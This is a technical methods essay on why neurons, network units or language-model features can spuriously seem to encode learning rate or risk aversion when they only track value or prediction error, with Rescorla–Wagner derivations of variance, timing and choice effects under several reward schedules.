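# Units that seem to encode learning rate or risk aversion because they track value or prediction error

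## What a parameter unit is and how a value unit can be mistaken for one

Individual people, animals and artificial agents differ in how quickly they learn from reward and how much risk they accept. Researchers describe these differences with behavioural parameters, such as learning rate and risk aversion. A behavioural parameter is a number that shapes an agent's choices and stays fixed for that agent, or for that agent in one condition. To find what carries a parameter inside the agent, some researchers record units and pick out those whose activity rises or falls with the parameter across agents. A unit is a single neuron, a hidden unit of an artificial network, or a feature that another algorithm has learned from a network's activity. Brain imaging studies apply the same analysis to a whole region.

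A behavioural parameter also affects the agent's internal computations on every trial. For example, a fast learner's expectations fluctuate more than a slow learner's. A unit that encodes only the current expectation will therefore behave differently in the two agents, and a researcher who sees only that difference may mistakenly conclude that the unit encodes the learning rate.

### The learning model

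Most of this research uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model of animal conditioning from 1972. On trial t the agent expects a reward V(t), the value, and receives a reward r(t). The gap between them is the prediction error δ(t), and the agent adds a fixed fraction of it, the learning rate α, to the value:

δ(t) = r(t) − V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + αδ(t)

Putting the first line into the second gives V(t+1) = (1 − α)V(t) + αr(t), so each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the latest reward. Repeating the substitution shows that a reward k trials before the latest one has weight α(1 − α)^k, which determines how far back the agent's memory reaches. At α = 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of 50% and the reward ten trials before it about 0.05%. At α = 0.05, the weights are 5% and about 3%.

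When there are two options, A and B, the agent keeps a value for each and updates the one it chose. The softmax rule turns the two values into a choice:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the difference in value determines the choice. If A's value is higher by 0.2, an agent with β = 1 picks A 55% of the time and an agent with β = 10 picks it 88% of the time. Researchers usually estimate α and β by searching for the pair that makes the agent's recorded choices most probable. Unlike α and β, value and prediction error change from trial to trial, so they are trial variables.

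Risk aversion is modelled with a curved utility function, such as u(x) = x^ρ with ρ below 1. The second $50 then adds less utility than the first, so a sure $50 is better than an even chance of $100. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) uses the standard behavioural test, in which an agent is risk-averse if the sure amount it would accept in place of a gamble is below the gamble's expected reward. With ρ = 0.5, that amount is $25 for the gamble above, half its expected reward of $50.

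### The two-level search

A search for parameter units has two steps. The researcher first reduces a unit's activity within each agent to one number, the unit score, such as the mean activity or the slope from regressing that activity on value. The researcher then correlates the scores with the fitted parameter across agents.

Schaaf, Miletić and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach*, set out the brain-imaging version, and count at least 12 studies of child and adolescent development that had used it by mid-2024. The researcher fits the learning model to person i's choices, computes that person's prediction errors trial by trial, and regresses the neural signal on them:

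signal_i(t) = φ_i δ_i(t) + noise

The slope φ is the coding gain, the change in activity per unit change in the trial variable. Studies compare φ across ages, diagnoses or fitted parameters. Schaaf and colleagues point out that φ is the size of the neural response relative to the size of the prediction errors, so two people can have the same φ and visibly different signals. It is easy to misread φ as the size of the response itself.

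Errors in the learning rate have little effect on the scoring step. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (Wilson and Niv, 2015) reanalysed two imaging datasets with learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and found that the neural results hardly changed. Researchers can therefore locate a prediction-error signal in the brain without knowing the learning rate precisely, but Wilson and Niv also concluded that the method is weak at establishing what an area computes. A close fit between a region's activity and δ is very weak evidence about which α produced that δ.

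### When several agents share a unit

The comparison step assumes that the same unit exists in every agent, which is automatically true when one network is tested under several conditions. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back on itself and so retains past trials, to choose between two options with shifting reward probabilities. They then froze its weights and ran it through stable and volatile periods. The learning rate estimated from its choices was higher in the volatile periods, and 37% of its units tracked the volatility. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) fitted α and β separately to blocks of ten episodes from a similar network and also found a higher α where rewards changed faster. As a control, the same fit was applied to an ordinary Rescorla–Wagner learner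 and recovered its fixed rate.

Unit 12's scores are comparable across the blocks of such an experiment because it is the same unit in each. But the reward schedule, the rule that generates the rewards, varies across blocks, so value and prediction error would differ between stable and volatile blocks even if the learning rate stayed constant.

With language models, researchers can run many agents from one set of weights. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) ran agents on Llama-3.3-70B in a foraging task with predators and fitted a learning rate to each. The learning rates averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.53 and 0.34 in humans. The agents had no distinct persona prompts, so some of that spread may be noise in the fit. Researchers can also change a model's condition on purpose. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steering a model towards fear lowered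 the fitted utility exponent ρ to below 1.

Units are harder to compare across separately trained networks, because unit 12 of one network has no particular relation to unit 12 of another. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, trained 15 agents at each of several discount rates, the parameter that sets how much later rewards count. Comparing units across such agents requires matching them first, typically by giving both networks the same input and correlating their activity. In language models, few units have a match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found matches for 1–5% of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found matches for 5.7% late in training, though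 the figure ranges from 2.4% to 11.3% depending on how strict the criterion is.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of a single GPT-2 model. These algorithms learn to break a network's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Because every run used the same network, this figure doesn't carry over to networks trained separately.

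Matching units by correlation can also fail when the agents differ in learning rate. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, simulated a neural signal that followed the values of a learner with α = 0.5. The signal correlated at 0.94 with those values but at only 0.78 with the values of a learner with α = 0.2 that had seen the same rewards. Two units that track their own agents' values perfectly could therefore fail a strict match because the agents differ in learning rate, the parameter under study. Prediction-error units would be less affected, since the corresponding correlations stayed at 0.94 or above.

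### One unit in two agents

Suppose the matching problem is solved and two agents share a unit that copies the prediction error exactly, with φ = 1. Schaaf and colleagues give the agents learning rates of 0.05 and 0.5, start both at a value of 0.5, and give both a reward of 1 on two consecutive trials. This example adds a third trial without reward.

| Trial | Reward | Value (α = 0.05) | Prediction error (α = 0.05) | Value (α = 0.5) | Prediction error (α = 0.5) |
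|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.549 | −0.549 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

On trial 2 the unit is nearly twice as active in the slow learner, which still expects less reward. On trial 3 its activity drops much further in the fast learner, which had learned to expect more. But the unit tracks prediction error in the same way in both agents, since regressing its activity on each agent's own prediction errors gives a slope of exactly 1.

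In a hundred agents with learning rates spread between those two, the unit's activity on trial 2 equals 0.5(1 − α). A researcher who used that activity as the unit score would find a correlation of exactly −1 with the learning rate, as strong as any real parameter unit could show.

The problem persists even with noisy data and proper statistics. Katahira and Toyama simulated 20 patients with α = 0.2 and 20 healthy controls with α = 0.4, and gave everyone the same coding gain. They then followed a common practice in psychiatric imaging and computed all the prediction errors with one shared learning rate, 0.3. The estimated gains differed significantly between the groups, although the simulated patients' response to prediction error was intact.

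### What makes a parameter unit spurious

Write a(t) for the unit's activity, x(t) for the trial variables at that moment, and θ for the behavioural parameter. A unit is a spurious parameter unit if its score correlates with θ across agents and yet

p(a(t) | x(t), θ) = p(a(t) | x(t))

The equation means that, given the trial variables, the activity is independent of the parameter. Both conditions can hold together because θ changes which values of x the agent encounters. A genuine parameter unit violates the equation because its activity still depends on θ when the trial variables are equal.

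Trial 1 in the table is a small test of this. Both agents have a value of 0.5 and receive 1, so their trial variables are the same, and the copying unit is 0.5 in both. A unit that carried δ + α would already differ between the agents, at 0.55 and 1.0.

The correlation behind a spurious parameter unit is real, so adding more agents only shrinks the p-value. Shuffling the parameters among the agents, the usual check against chance, won't reveal the error either, because the score and the parameter do go together. The mistake is to conclude from this correlation that the unit encodes the learning rate.

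The definition depends on the list of trial variables. Suppose a unit carries αδ, the amount by which the value is about to change. If the list contains only reward, value and prediction error, this is a parameter unit, because on trial 1 it is 0.025 in one agent and 0.25 in the other. If the list also includes the size of the update, the same unit just copies a trial variable. Either description is defensible, but a claim to have found a parameter unit means little without the list. If the list is too short, a unit can count as a parameter unit when it actually carries a variable missing from the list. Too long a list makes the test impossible, because the update divided by the prediction error is α, so two agents with different learning rates can match on both only when the prediction error is zero.

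The work of Zhu and colleagues shows how easily a variable that changes from trial to trial can be labelled as a parameter. They had the language model Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, estimated from these how strongly it preferred each gamble, and regressed the preferences on its internal activity. They took the regression weights to reflect the model's risk preference. But the quantity they regressed varies from gamble to gamble within a single model, which makes it closer to value than to risk aversion. When they added the weights to the model's activity, it chose the risky option more often, and when they subtracted them, it did so less often. Weights that captured risk preference would have these effects, but so, plausibly, would weights that captured how attractive a gamble looks.

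### Decodable and encoded

One could fairly object that the copying unit does encode the learning rate, α. A fast learner's prediction errors vary more, so a later stage of the brain or network could work out α from how much the unit's activity varies.

The learning rate can be decoded from the unit, meaning that some function of its activity, over enough trials, predicts α. A unit encodes α itself only if its activity at a given moment differs with α when the trial variables are equal. Decodability is too weak a standard for encoding because the agent's choices also meet it. The researchers obtained α from those choices, but nobody would say that the response button encodes the learning rate.

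A later stage that measured the swing would be a parameter unit by the definition above, because its output would differ between a fast and a slow learner even when both had the same value and the same prediction error. The objection therefore points to a second unit that a researcher could look for, but it does not make the first one a parameter unit. Prediction errors also vary more when rewards are noisier, so without some information about the reward schedule, the second unit's output would not distinguish fast learning from noisy rewards.

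Work on artificial agents often moves from one sense to the other. For *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), researchers trained recurrent agents to work alongside partners that each had fixed speeds at their tasks. Linear probes, simple models trained to predict a property from hidden activity, could not recover a partner's speed at the start of an episode but improved as the agent watched the partner work. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned to encode information about its partners. It may well have learned a variable for speed, but the probes would improve in the same way if the hidden state only kept a running record of the partner's recent moves. Probe accuracy was clearly lower for agents that could not influence what their partner did. This is evidence that training shaped what the network retained, but it doesn't show whether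 the network retained the partner's speed or only its recent moves.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, similarly object that probes on a model's full hidden state show that reward information can be decoded, but not how the model organizes it. They found "value neurons", which predict whether the model will reach a correct answer, and "dopamine neurons", which track step-by-step changes in that prospect, a form of prediction error. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict value. Zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time cut a model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that simply have large activations. The positions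 of the value neurons also overlapped more than chance would predict between two models tuned from the same base, so a researcher could use their positions in one model to guide the search in the other. If two such models differed in learning rate or risk aversion, the researcher might well mistake these neurons for units that encode that parameter.

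## How the learning rate changes the spread and timing of value and prediction error

The update rule and the reward schedule together determine the variance, mean and timing of V and δ. These properties determine how much a unit that copies V or δ differs between a fast and a slow learner.

### Independent rewards

In the simplest schedule, every reward is an independent draw from one distribution with mean m and variance s². The update rule is V(t+1) = (1 − α)V(t) + αr(t). Since V(t) depends only on earlier rewards, it is independent of r(t), and the variances of the two terms add:

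Var(V(t+1)) = (1 − α)²Var(V(t)) + α²s²

After many trials the variance stops changing, so both sides contain the same Var(V). Solving for it gives

Var(V) = αs² / (2 − α)

The prediction error r(t) − V(t) is a difference between two independent quantities, so their variances add again:

Var(δ) = s² + αs² / (2 − α) = 2s² / (2 − α)

The first formula is well known in quality control, where engineers track a manufacturing process with the same recursion, called an exponentially weighted moving average. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives the same variance. Katahira and Toyama give the second formula for rewards of 1 or 0, where s² = p(1 − p) for a reward probability p. One line of their methods assigns the same expression to V, but this must be a mistake, because a later formula in the paper requires the factor α/(2 − α).

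With s² = 1, the formulas give the following for a slow and a fast learner. The last two columns show the correlation between one trial and the next.

| α | Var(V) | Var(δ) | Lag-1 correlation of V | Lag-1 correlation of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 1.05 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The variance of value is 6.3 times as large in the fast learner (2.5 times in standard deviation), while the variance of the prediction error is only 1.27 times as large (1.13 times in standard deviation). The prediction error changes so little because it includes the reward itself, which varies equally for both agents. Var(δ) only doubles as α rises from near 0 to 1, whereas the variance of value rises from near zero to s². Under a fixed schedule, value units are therefore far more susceptible to the artefact than prediction-error units.

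Katahira and Toyama simulated patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and controls with a learning rate of 0.4, and both groups received a reward on 40% of trials. By these formulas, the variance of value was 0.027 in the patients and more than double that, 0.060, in the controls. The variance of the prediction error differed less, at 0.267 in the patients and 0.300 in the controls. Schaaf and colleagues also found that the variance of the prediction error increased with the learning rate when they averaged 50 simulated datasets at each rate.

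### Timing

Each update multiplies the value's distance from its mean by 1 − α and then adds noise from the latest reward. The correlation between values k trials apart is therefore (1 − α)^k. A deviation from the mean takes 6.6 trials to halve at α = 0.1 and one trial at α = 0.5. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university course notes, warns that successive averages are highly correlated and that tests that assume independent points don't apply. This slow decay also produces false positives in searches for value units.

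For the prediction error, the calculation (derived here) takes one more step. The reward on trial t+k is new, so δ(t+k) can be related to δ(t) only through V(t+k). That value contains r(t) with weight α(1 − α)^(k−1) and V(t) with weight (1 − α)^k. For k of 1 or more, this gives

Cov(δ(t), δ(t+k)) = −α(1 − α)^(k−1)s² + (1 − α)^k · αs² / (2 − α) = −α(1 − α)^(k−1)s² / (2 − α)

Dividing by Var(δ) gives a correlation of −(α/2)(1 − α)^(k−1). It is negative because a better-than-expected outcome raises the expectation, which slightly lowers the next error on average.

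If a researcher ranked units by how long their activity persists, units that only track value would be ordered almost perfectly by learning rate, with the slowest learners ranked highest. Prediction-error units would show a weaker pattern, and their trial-to-trial correlation would have the opposite sign.

Value and prediction error on the same trial are also correlated, at −√(α/2), which is −0.22 for the slow learner and −0.50 for the fast one. This follows from the variances above, because the covariance of V with r − V is −Var(V). A unit that encodes only prediction error will therefore look more like it encodes value negatively in a fast learner than in a slow one.

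### Short blocks

Over a long run with a constant reward mean m, V averages m and δ averages zero whatever the learning rate α, so the mean activity of a unit that copies V or δ does not depend on α. In short blocks, mean activity can depend on α, because much of the block may pass before the agent has learned the mean.

The update rule adds αδ(t) to the value on every trial, so over T trials the value moves by α times the sum of the errors. Rearranging gives

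mean δ = (V(T+1) − V(1)) / (αT)

This is exact for any sequence of rewards, provided the agent updates the same value on every trial with the same α. If the rewards have mean m, the expected distance between value and m shrinks by a factor of 1 − α per trial, so the expected mean error is

(m − V(1)) · [1 − (1 − α)^T] / (αT)

With 20 trials and a starting value of zero, the mean prediction error is 0.64m at α = 0.05 and 0.10m at α = 0.5. The fast learner reaches the right value within a few trials, after which its errors roughly cancel. The slow learner has covered only 64% of the distance by the end of the block, so most of its errors tend to be positive. Mean value equals the mean reward minus the mean error, so it is lower in the slow learner (0.36m) than in the fast one (0.90m).

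These differences are large enough to show up in a single block. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on half the trials, the expected mean errors are 0.32 and 0.05. Chance variation in the rewards gives these means standard deviations of about 0.07 and 0.03 (calculated here from the variance of V(T+1) after a fixed start).

The sign of the correlation between α and mean error depends on the agent's starting value. An agent that starts at the true mean, V(1) = m, has an expected mean error of zero at any learning rate. If it starts at 1 when the true mean is 0.5, the two figures become −0.32 and −0.05, and the correlation changes sign. Researchers usually have to assume the starting value. Katahira and Toyama set it to 0 unless they state otherwise, while Schaaf and colleagues use 0.5 in their worked example. In a task with even odds of reward, assuming 0 implies a sizeable artefact in the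 mean error, while assuming 0.5 implies none.

The effect is smaller in longer blocks. With 200 trials and a starting value of zero, the mean errors are 0.10m and 0.01m. But if every block introduces new options, learning restarts each time, so ten 20-trial blocks have the same problem as one, with less noise.

The spread of value also takes time to build up. Lucas and Saccucci give the exact variance after n updates from a fixed start as the long-run variance multiplied by 1 − (1 − α)^(2n). The variance takes 23 updates to reach 90% of its long-run level at α = 0.05, but only 2 at α = 0.5.

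The spread of a slow learner's value looks even smaller when measured within one block, because the value hardly moves in 20 trials. Even long after both agents have settled, the variance of value inside a 20-trial block averages 27% of the long-run variance at α = 0.05 and 86% at α = 0.5 (calculated here from the autocorrelations). The variance of value therefore differs between these two agents by a factor of 13 in the long run but about 42 within a block. For prediction errors, the factor stays close to 1.3.

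### Drifting rewards

In many tasks the average reward changes over time, so that a good outcome now makes a good outcome on the next trial more likely. Wilson and Niv derived variance equations that cover such schedules. Write C(k) for the covariance between rewards k trials apart, so that C(0) is the total reward variance. In a long run, with the means subtracted, their equations become

Var(V) = α/(2 − α) · [C(0) + 2 Σ (1 − α)^k C(k)]

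Var(δ) = 2/(2 − α) · [C(0) − α Σ (1 − α)^(k−1) C(k)]

where both sums run over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Independent rewards have C(k) = 0 for every such k, which gives back the earlier formulas.

The second equation shows how drift can reverse the pattern. If neighbouring rewards are similar, the sum is positive, and a higher α subtracts more from the variance of the prediction error. At small α, this variance falls overall as α rises whenever the autocorrelations of the reward add up to more than one half, a condition derived here by differentiating Var(δ) at α = 0. Researchers can use it to predict the direction of the artefact from the reward sequence alone.

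Wilson and Niv's main example is a task in which people made 300 choices among four options. Each option's mean reward wandered from trial to trial and decayed slowly towards a central level:

m(t+1) = γm(t) + random step of variance d²

Here m(t) is the distance from that central level, and each reward adds independent noise of variance s² to it. The noise had a standard deviation of 4 and the random step one of 2.8, a ratio of 0.7, and γ was about 0.98. In units where s² = 1, this makes d² = 0.49, and the long-run variance of the mean is M = d²/(1 − γ²) = 12.4. The covariances are then C(0) = s² + M and C(k) = γ^k M. Writing q for (1 − α)γ and summing the geometric series gives

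Var(V) = α/(2 − α) · [s² + M(1 + q)/(1 − q)]

Var(δ) = 2/(2 − α) · [s² + M(1 − γ)/(1 − q)]

The table evaluates these two expressions, which are derived here from the general equations.

| α | Var(V) | Var(δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 3.26 |
| 0.3 | 11.9 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 1.98 |
| 0.7 | 12.8 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 13.1 | 2.32 |

When α increases from 0.1 to 0.5, the variance of the prediction error now falls by 39%, whereas it rose by 27% under independent rewards. The variance of value rises by only 19%, compared with more than sixfold before. Prediction-error units are now more prone than value units to a spurious relationship with learning rate, and the sign of that relationship is reversed. An experimenter can use this reversal to test whether a unit's apparent encoding of learning rate is spurious.

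Var(δ) falls until α reaches about 0.49 and then rises, so agents with learning rates of 0.30 and 0.73 have nearly the same variance of 2.10. In a study of agents with learning rates from 0.1 to 0.5, prediction-error units would therefore vary less in faster learners. If the agents ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 instead, the units would vary more in faster learners, even with the same task and coding.

Var(δ) has a minimum because a slow learner lags behind the moving mean, while a fast learner overreacts to noise in individual rewards. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* also distinguishes drift from outcome noise, and shows that they have opposite effects on an ideal learner's learning rate. When the mean drifts without decay, setting the derivative of Var(δ) to zero gives α² = (d²/s²)(1 − α). For d/s = 0.7, α is again close to 0.50.

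The lag also affects the timing of the errors. At α = 0.1, successive prediction errors correlate at +0.58, because the agent's value estimate stays too low for many trials while the mean rises and too high while it falls. At α = 0.5, the correlation is −0.01. Under independent rewards, the correlations were −0.05 at α = 0.1 and −0.25 at α = 0.5.

The reversal requires both drift and a mean that persists from trial to trial. In Wilson and Niv's second example, with γ = 0.1 and a ratio of 4.5, the mean makes large jumps that fade almost immediately. Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the variance of the prediction error rises from 22.3 to 27.2 and that of value from 1.3 to 7.9, much as with independent rewards. The autocorrelations of the reward add up to only 0.11, compared with 45 in the first example. When γ is at or below one third, their sum can never exceed one half, so the reversal cannot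 occur however large the drift.

Katahira and Toyama reached a compatible result by simulating drifting Gaussian rewards, drifting reward probabilities and reward probabilities that switched abruptly. As the rewards became more autocorrelated, the spurious difference between their two groups shrank and in some cases changed sign.

Drift also reverses the advantage of prediction-error units over value units when researchers match units across agents. For two learners with α = 0.1 and α = 0.5 that receive the same rewards, Wilson and Niv's covariance equations give correlations of 0.69 between the learners' values and 0.92 between their prediction errors under independent rewards. Under the slow drift, the correlations are 0.94 for values and 0.75 for prediction errors. One sentence in Wilson and Niv's results describes values as the more sensitive variable in this task, but their plots agree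 with the calculation here.

The variance of value is reliably close to 10 or 12 only in a long session, because the drifting mean has a memory of about 50 trials and a few hundred trials contain only a handful of independent swings. The variance also depends heavily on the exact decay. Raising γ from 0.98 to the task's stated 0.9836 increases the variances of value to 13.1 and 15.1 but barely changes those of the prediction error, which become 3.32 and 1.98.

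### When the agent chooses its rewards

All these formulas assume that rewards arrive regardless of what the agent does, but in most tasks the agent's choices determine which rewards it sees.

As a result, each option's value changes less often. If the agent picks option A on a random fraction f of trials, the correlation between A's values k trials apart is (1 − fα)^k. For a learner with α = 0.5 that picks A one time in five, this correlation is multiplied by 0.9 for each trial of separation, the same as for a learner with α = 0.1 that picks A every time. The long-run variance of A's value is still αs²/(2 − α), because the value doesn't change between choices of A.

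Real agents tend to return to options that have rewarded them rather than choosing at random, but part of the passive theory still holds. If A's rewards are independent draws, they remain independent however the agent decides when to choose A. On the trials where the agent chose A, the value of A is therefore the same moving average as before, and the long-run variances of V and δ are unchanged. This would explain a result from Schaaf and colleagues, who simulated a choice task with 1,000 trials per dataset and a wide range of inverse temperatures. The variance of the prediction error was almost unrelated to the inverse temperature, with a correlation of −0.06.

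Analysing all trials together causes a problem because the agent's choices affect which errors get corrected. An agent that has had bad luck with A avoids it, so a value that is too low stays too low for a long time, whereas a value that is too high leads to more choices of A, which soon correct it. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) describes this asymmetry for ordinary averages, where it biases the estimated means downwards. In learning agents it produces the hot stove effect, in which an agent becomes risk-averse simply because it stops sampling a variable option after a bad run. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* studies this effect with the same update rule and softmax choice.

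A simple case, derived here, shows how large the distortion can be. A safe option always pays m, which the agent already knows. A risky option pays normally distributed rewards with the same mean and a variance of 1. When the risky option's value is V, an agent that follows the softmax rule waits 1 + exp(−β(V − m)) trials, on average, before updating it. Averaging over the normal distribution of V gives a mean wait of 1 + w, where w = exp(β²Var(V)/2) and Var(V) is the passive variance. From this it follows that

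share of trials on the risky option = 1/(1 + w)

mean value of the risky option over all trials = m − β · Var(V) · w/(1 + w)

Prediction errors on the safe option are zero, so the variance of the prediction error over all trials is the passive variance multiplied by the risky option's share of trials. The results below use β = 3.

| α | Share of risky choices | Mean value of risky option | Var(δ), all trials | Var(δ), passive |
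|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | m − 0.09 | 0.46 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 18% | m − 0.82 | 0.24 | 1.33 |

The fast learner's value estimates swing more widely, so a bad run makes it avoid the risky option more strongly and for longer. A unit that encodes the risky option's value therefore has a lower mean in fast learners, although the passive theory predicts no difference in a long run. The variance of the prediction error also falls as α increases instead of rising, even though the rewards don't drift, because the fast learner spends most of its time on an option that produces no prediction error. With β = 1, the agent avoids the risky option much less, and the variance rises with α again, from 0.52 to 0.61. The sign of the artefact under active choice can therefore depend on β.

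The bias can also be upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that favouring options with high past rewards biases their averages downwards, while selecting an option for analysis because its average is high, or stopping the experiment at a favourable moment, biases them upwards, so the net bias can have either sign. These results concern plain averages, but a researcher who tracks the value of whichever option currently looks best makes a similar selection. For tasks with several options that all need learning, the safest way to predict the artefact is to simulate the actual task with the fitted parameters.

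### Learning rates that change, and agents with many states

The formulas also assume one constant α. Schaaf and colleagues point out that some people learn less from each outcome as they become more confident. In the extreme case where α is 1/n on the nth reward, the value is the average of all rewards so far. Its variance is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero, and the variance of the prediction error settles at s². A single fitted learning rate would wrongly predict a permanent spread in this agent's value. The formulas don't cover agents with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors either.

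Many artificial agents learn a value for each action in each state, and estimate it partly from their own values for the next state. Q-learning is the best-known method of this kind. Zhang and Xie (2024) prove in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* that with a small, constant α, the values keep fluctuating indefinitely, with a stable long-run distribution. Their upper limit on the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to α. An upper limit doesn't guarantee that every increase in α raises the variance, although this is true for a single value with independent rewards.

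They also find that when each state has a single best action, the long-run average of the values differs from the correct values by αB plus smaller terms, where B depends on the task but not on α. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) describes a similar difference for a broader class of learning algorithms with a constant step size. In a Q-learning agent, a value unit's mean activity can therefore vary with the learning rate even after unlimited training. Zhang and Xie's proof assumes that a fixed policy selects the actions, so it doesn't cover an agent whose changing values also affect which actions it takes.

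## How risk aversion and other parameters change the same variables

Risk aversion can change value and prediction error in two ways. If the agent has a curved utility function, the curve changes the size of every value the agent computes. Risk aversion also changes which options the agent picks, and therefore which rewards it receives. The size of the first effect depends partly on the arbitrary scale chosen for utility, but a researcher can measure the effect on rewards directly from the data.

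### Curvature rescales value

Under the utility function u(x) = x^ρ, a chance p of gaining g is worth p·g^ρ. Suppose an agent sees gains spread evenly between $0 and $10 and, independently, probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising ρ from 0.75 (risk-averse) to 1.25 (risk-seeking) then triples the standard deviation of expected utility (calculated here). A unit that copied expected utility would therefore vary three times as much in the risk-seeking agent, even if its response per unit of utility were the same in both. From this difference alone, a researcher could wrongly conclude that risk aversion changes how the unit encodes utility.

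### Risk aversion changes which rewards the agent receives

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. Both options have a mean reward of 5, and the gamble has a variance of 25. If the agent gambles on a fraction f of trials, its rewards have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25f. The variance is 5 for a cautious agent that gambles on 20% of trials and 20 for a bold one that gambles on 80%.

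Once both agents have learned that each option gives an average reward of 5, the prediction error is zero after the sure option and 5 or −5 after the gamble. The variance of the error is again 5 in the cautious agent and 20 in the bold one. A unit whose activity equals the reward or the prediction error has the same mean in both agents, but twice the standard deviation in the bold one. A unit that tracks the size of the error regardless of sign has a mean of 1 in the cautious agent and 4 in the bold one.

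The mean reward is equal for both agents only because the two options give the same reward on average. If the gamble gave 0 or 12, the mean reward would be 5.2 for the cautious agent and 5.8 for the bold one.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes artificial agents with an adjustable risk parameter that chose between a certain urn and a risky one. Agents with more risk-averse settings chose the certain urn more often. But on the first trial, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents all chose it, and the pattern of choices stabilized only after about eight trials. A unit that copies the reward should therefore look the same in the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents at the start of an episode and differ between them later.

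*Deconstructing risk*, a brain imaging study, reports that activity in the posterior parietal cortex was higher for gambles than for sure options in people who disliked variance, and lower in people who sought it. The signal could depend on risk attitude. But people who dislike variance probably gamble mostly when the decision is close, so a region that responds to close decisions could show the same pattern without encoding risk aversion.

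An agent can also seem risk-averse because of the rewards it has received. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, an algorithm with no risk parameter that usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and otherwise picks at random. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. They proved that the probability of choosing the safe lever approaches one if the rate of random choice falls towards zero, but not too fast. This is another example of the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias arises even if a bad impression only makes the agent sample an option less often, rather than avoid it altogether.

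A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of learning rate for an effect of risk aversion. In the earlier softmax example, the fast learner took the risky option far less often than the slow learner did, although neither had any built-in risk aversion.

### Other ways to build in risk aversion

Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review several ways to make a learner risk-averse. One is to penalize the variance of returns, and another is to use a higher learning rate for negative prediction errors than for positive ones. They describe an imaging study by Niv and colleagues in which a model with these unequal learning rates fitted people's choices better than one with a curved utility function.

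The two models imply different prediction errors, even when they assign a gamble the same value. For example, if an agent has a learning rate of 0.1 for positive errors and 0.2 for negative ones, its average value for the gamble on 0 or 10 settles at 3.33, where the expected upward and downward updates cancel (0.1 × 6.67 = 0.2 × 3.33). The gamble pays 5 on average, so the mean prediction error on gamble trials stays at 1.67 however long the session lasts.

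An agent with ρ = 0.63 would also accept a sure 3.33 in place of the gamble. But it learns the average utility correctly, so its prediction errors average zero in the long run. The mean activity of a prediction-error unit would therefore vary with risk aversion among agents of the first kind but not the second.

Risk attitude may not be constant. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (Moeller, Grohn and colleagues, 2021) uses a theory of learning in the basal ganglia to predict that positive prediction errors make people more risk-seeking and negative ones make them more risk-averse, and reports behavioural evidence for the link. If this is right, part of what researchers fit as a fixed parameter varies from trial to trial.

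### The scale of utility is a convention

The table below, calculated for this report, combines curvature with the change in rewards. The agent knows what rewards both options give and uses the softmax rule with β = 1 to choose between the sure 5 and the gamble. The last column is in units of utility.

| ρ | Share of gambles | Variance of reward | Variance of prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 8.5 | 0.85 |
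| 0.75 | 37% | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 20.1 | 63.6 |

The variance of the prediction error rises 74-fold from the top row to the bottom. More frequent gambling accounts for a factor of 2.4, and the curve for the remaining factor of 32.

Choices alone don't support that factor of 32. The softmax rule depends only on β times a difference in utility, so adding a constant to every utility leaves the predicted choices the same, as does multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten. Because choices don't determine the origin or scale of utility, the researcher has to pick a scale, usually by putting dollar amounts into the formula.

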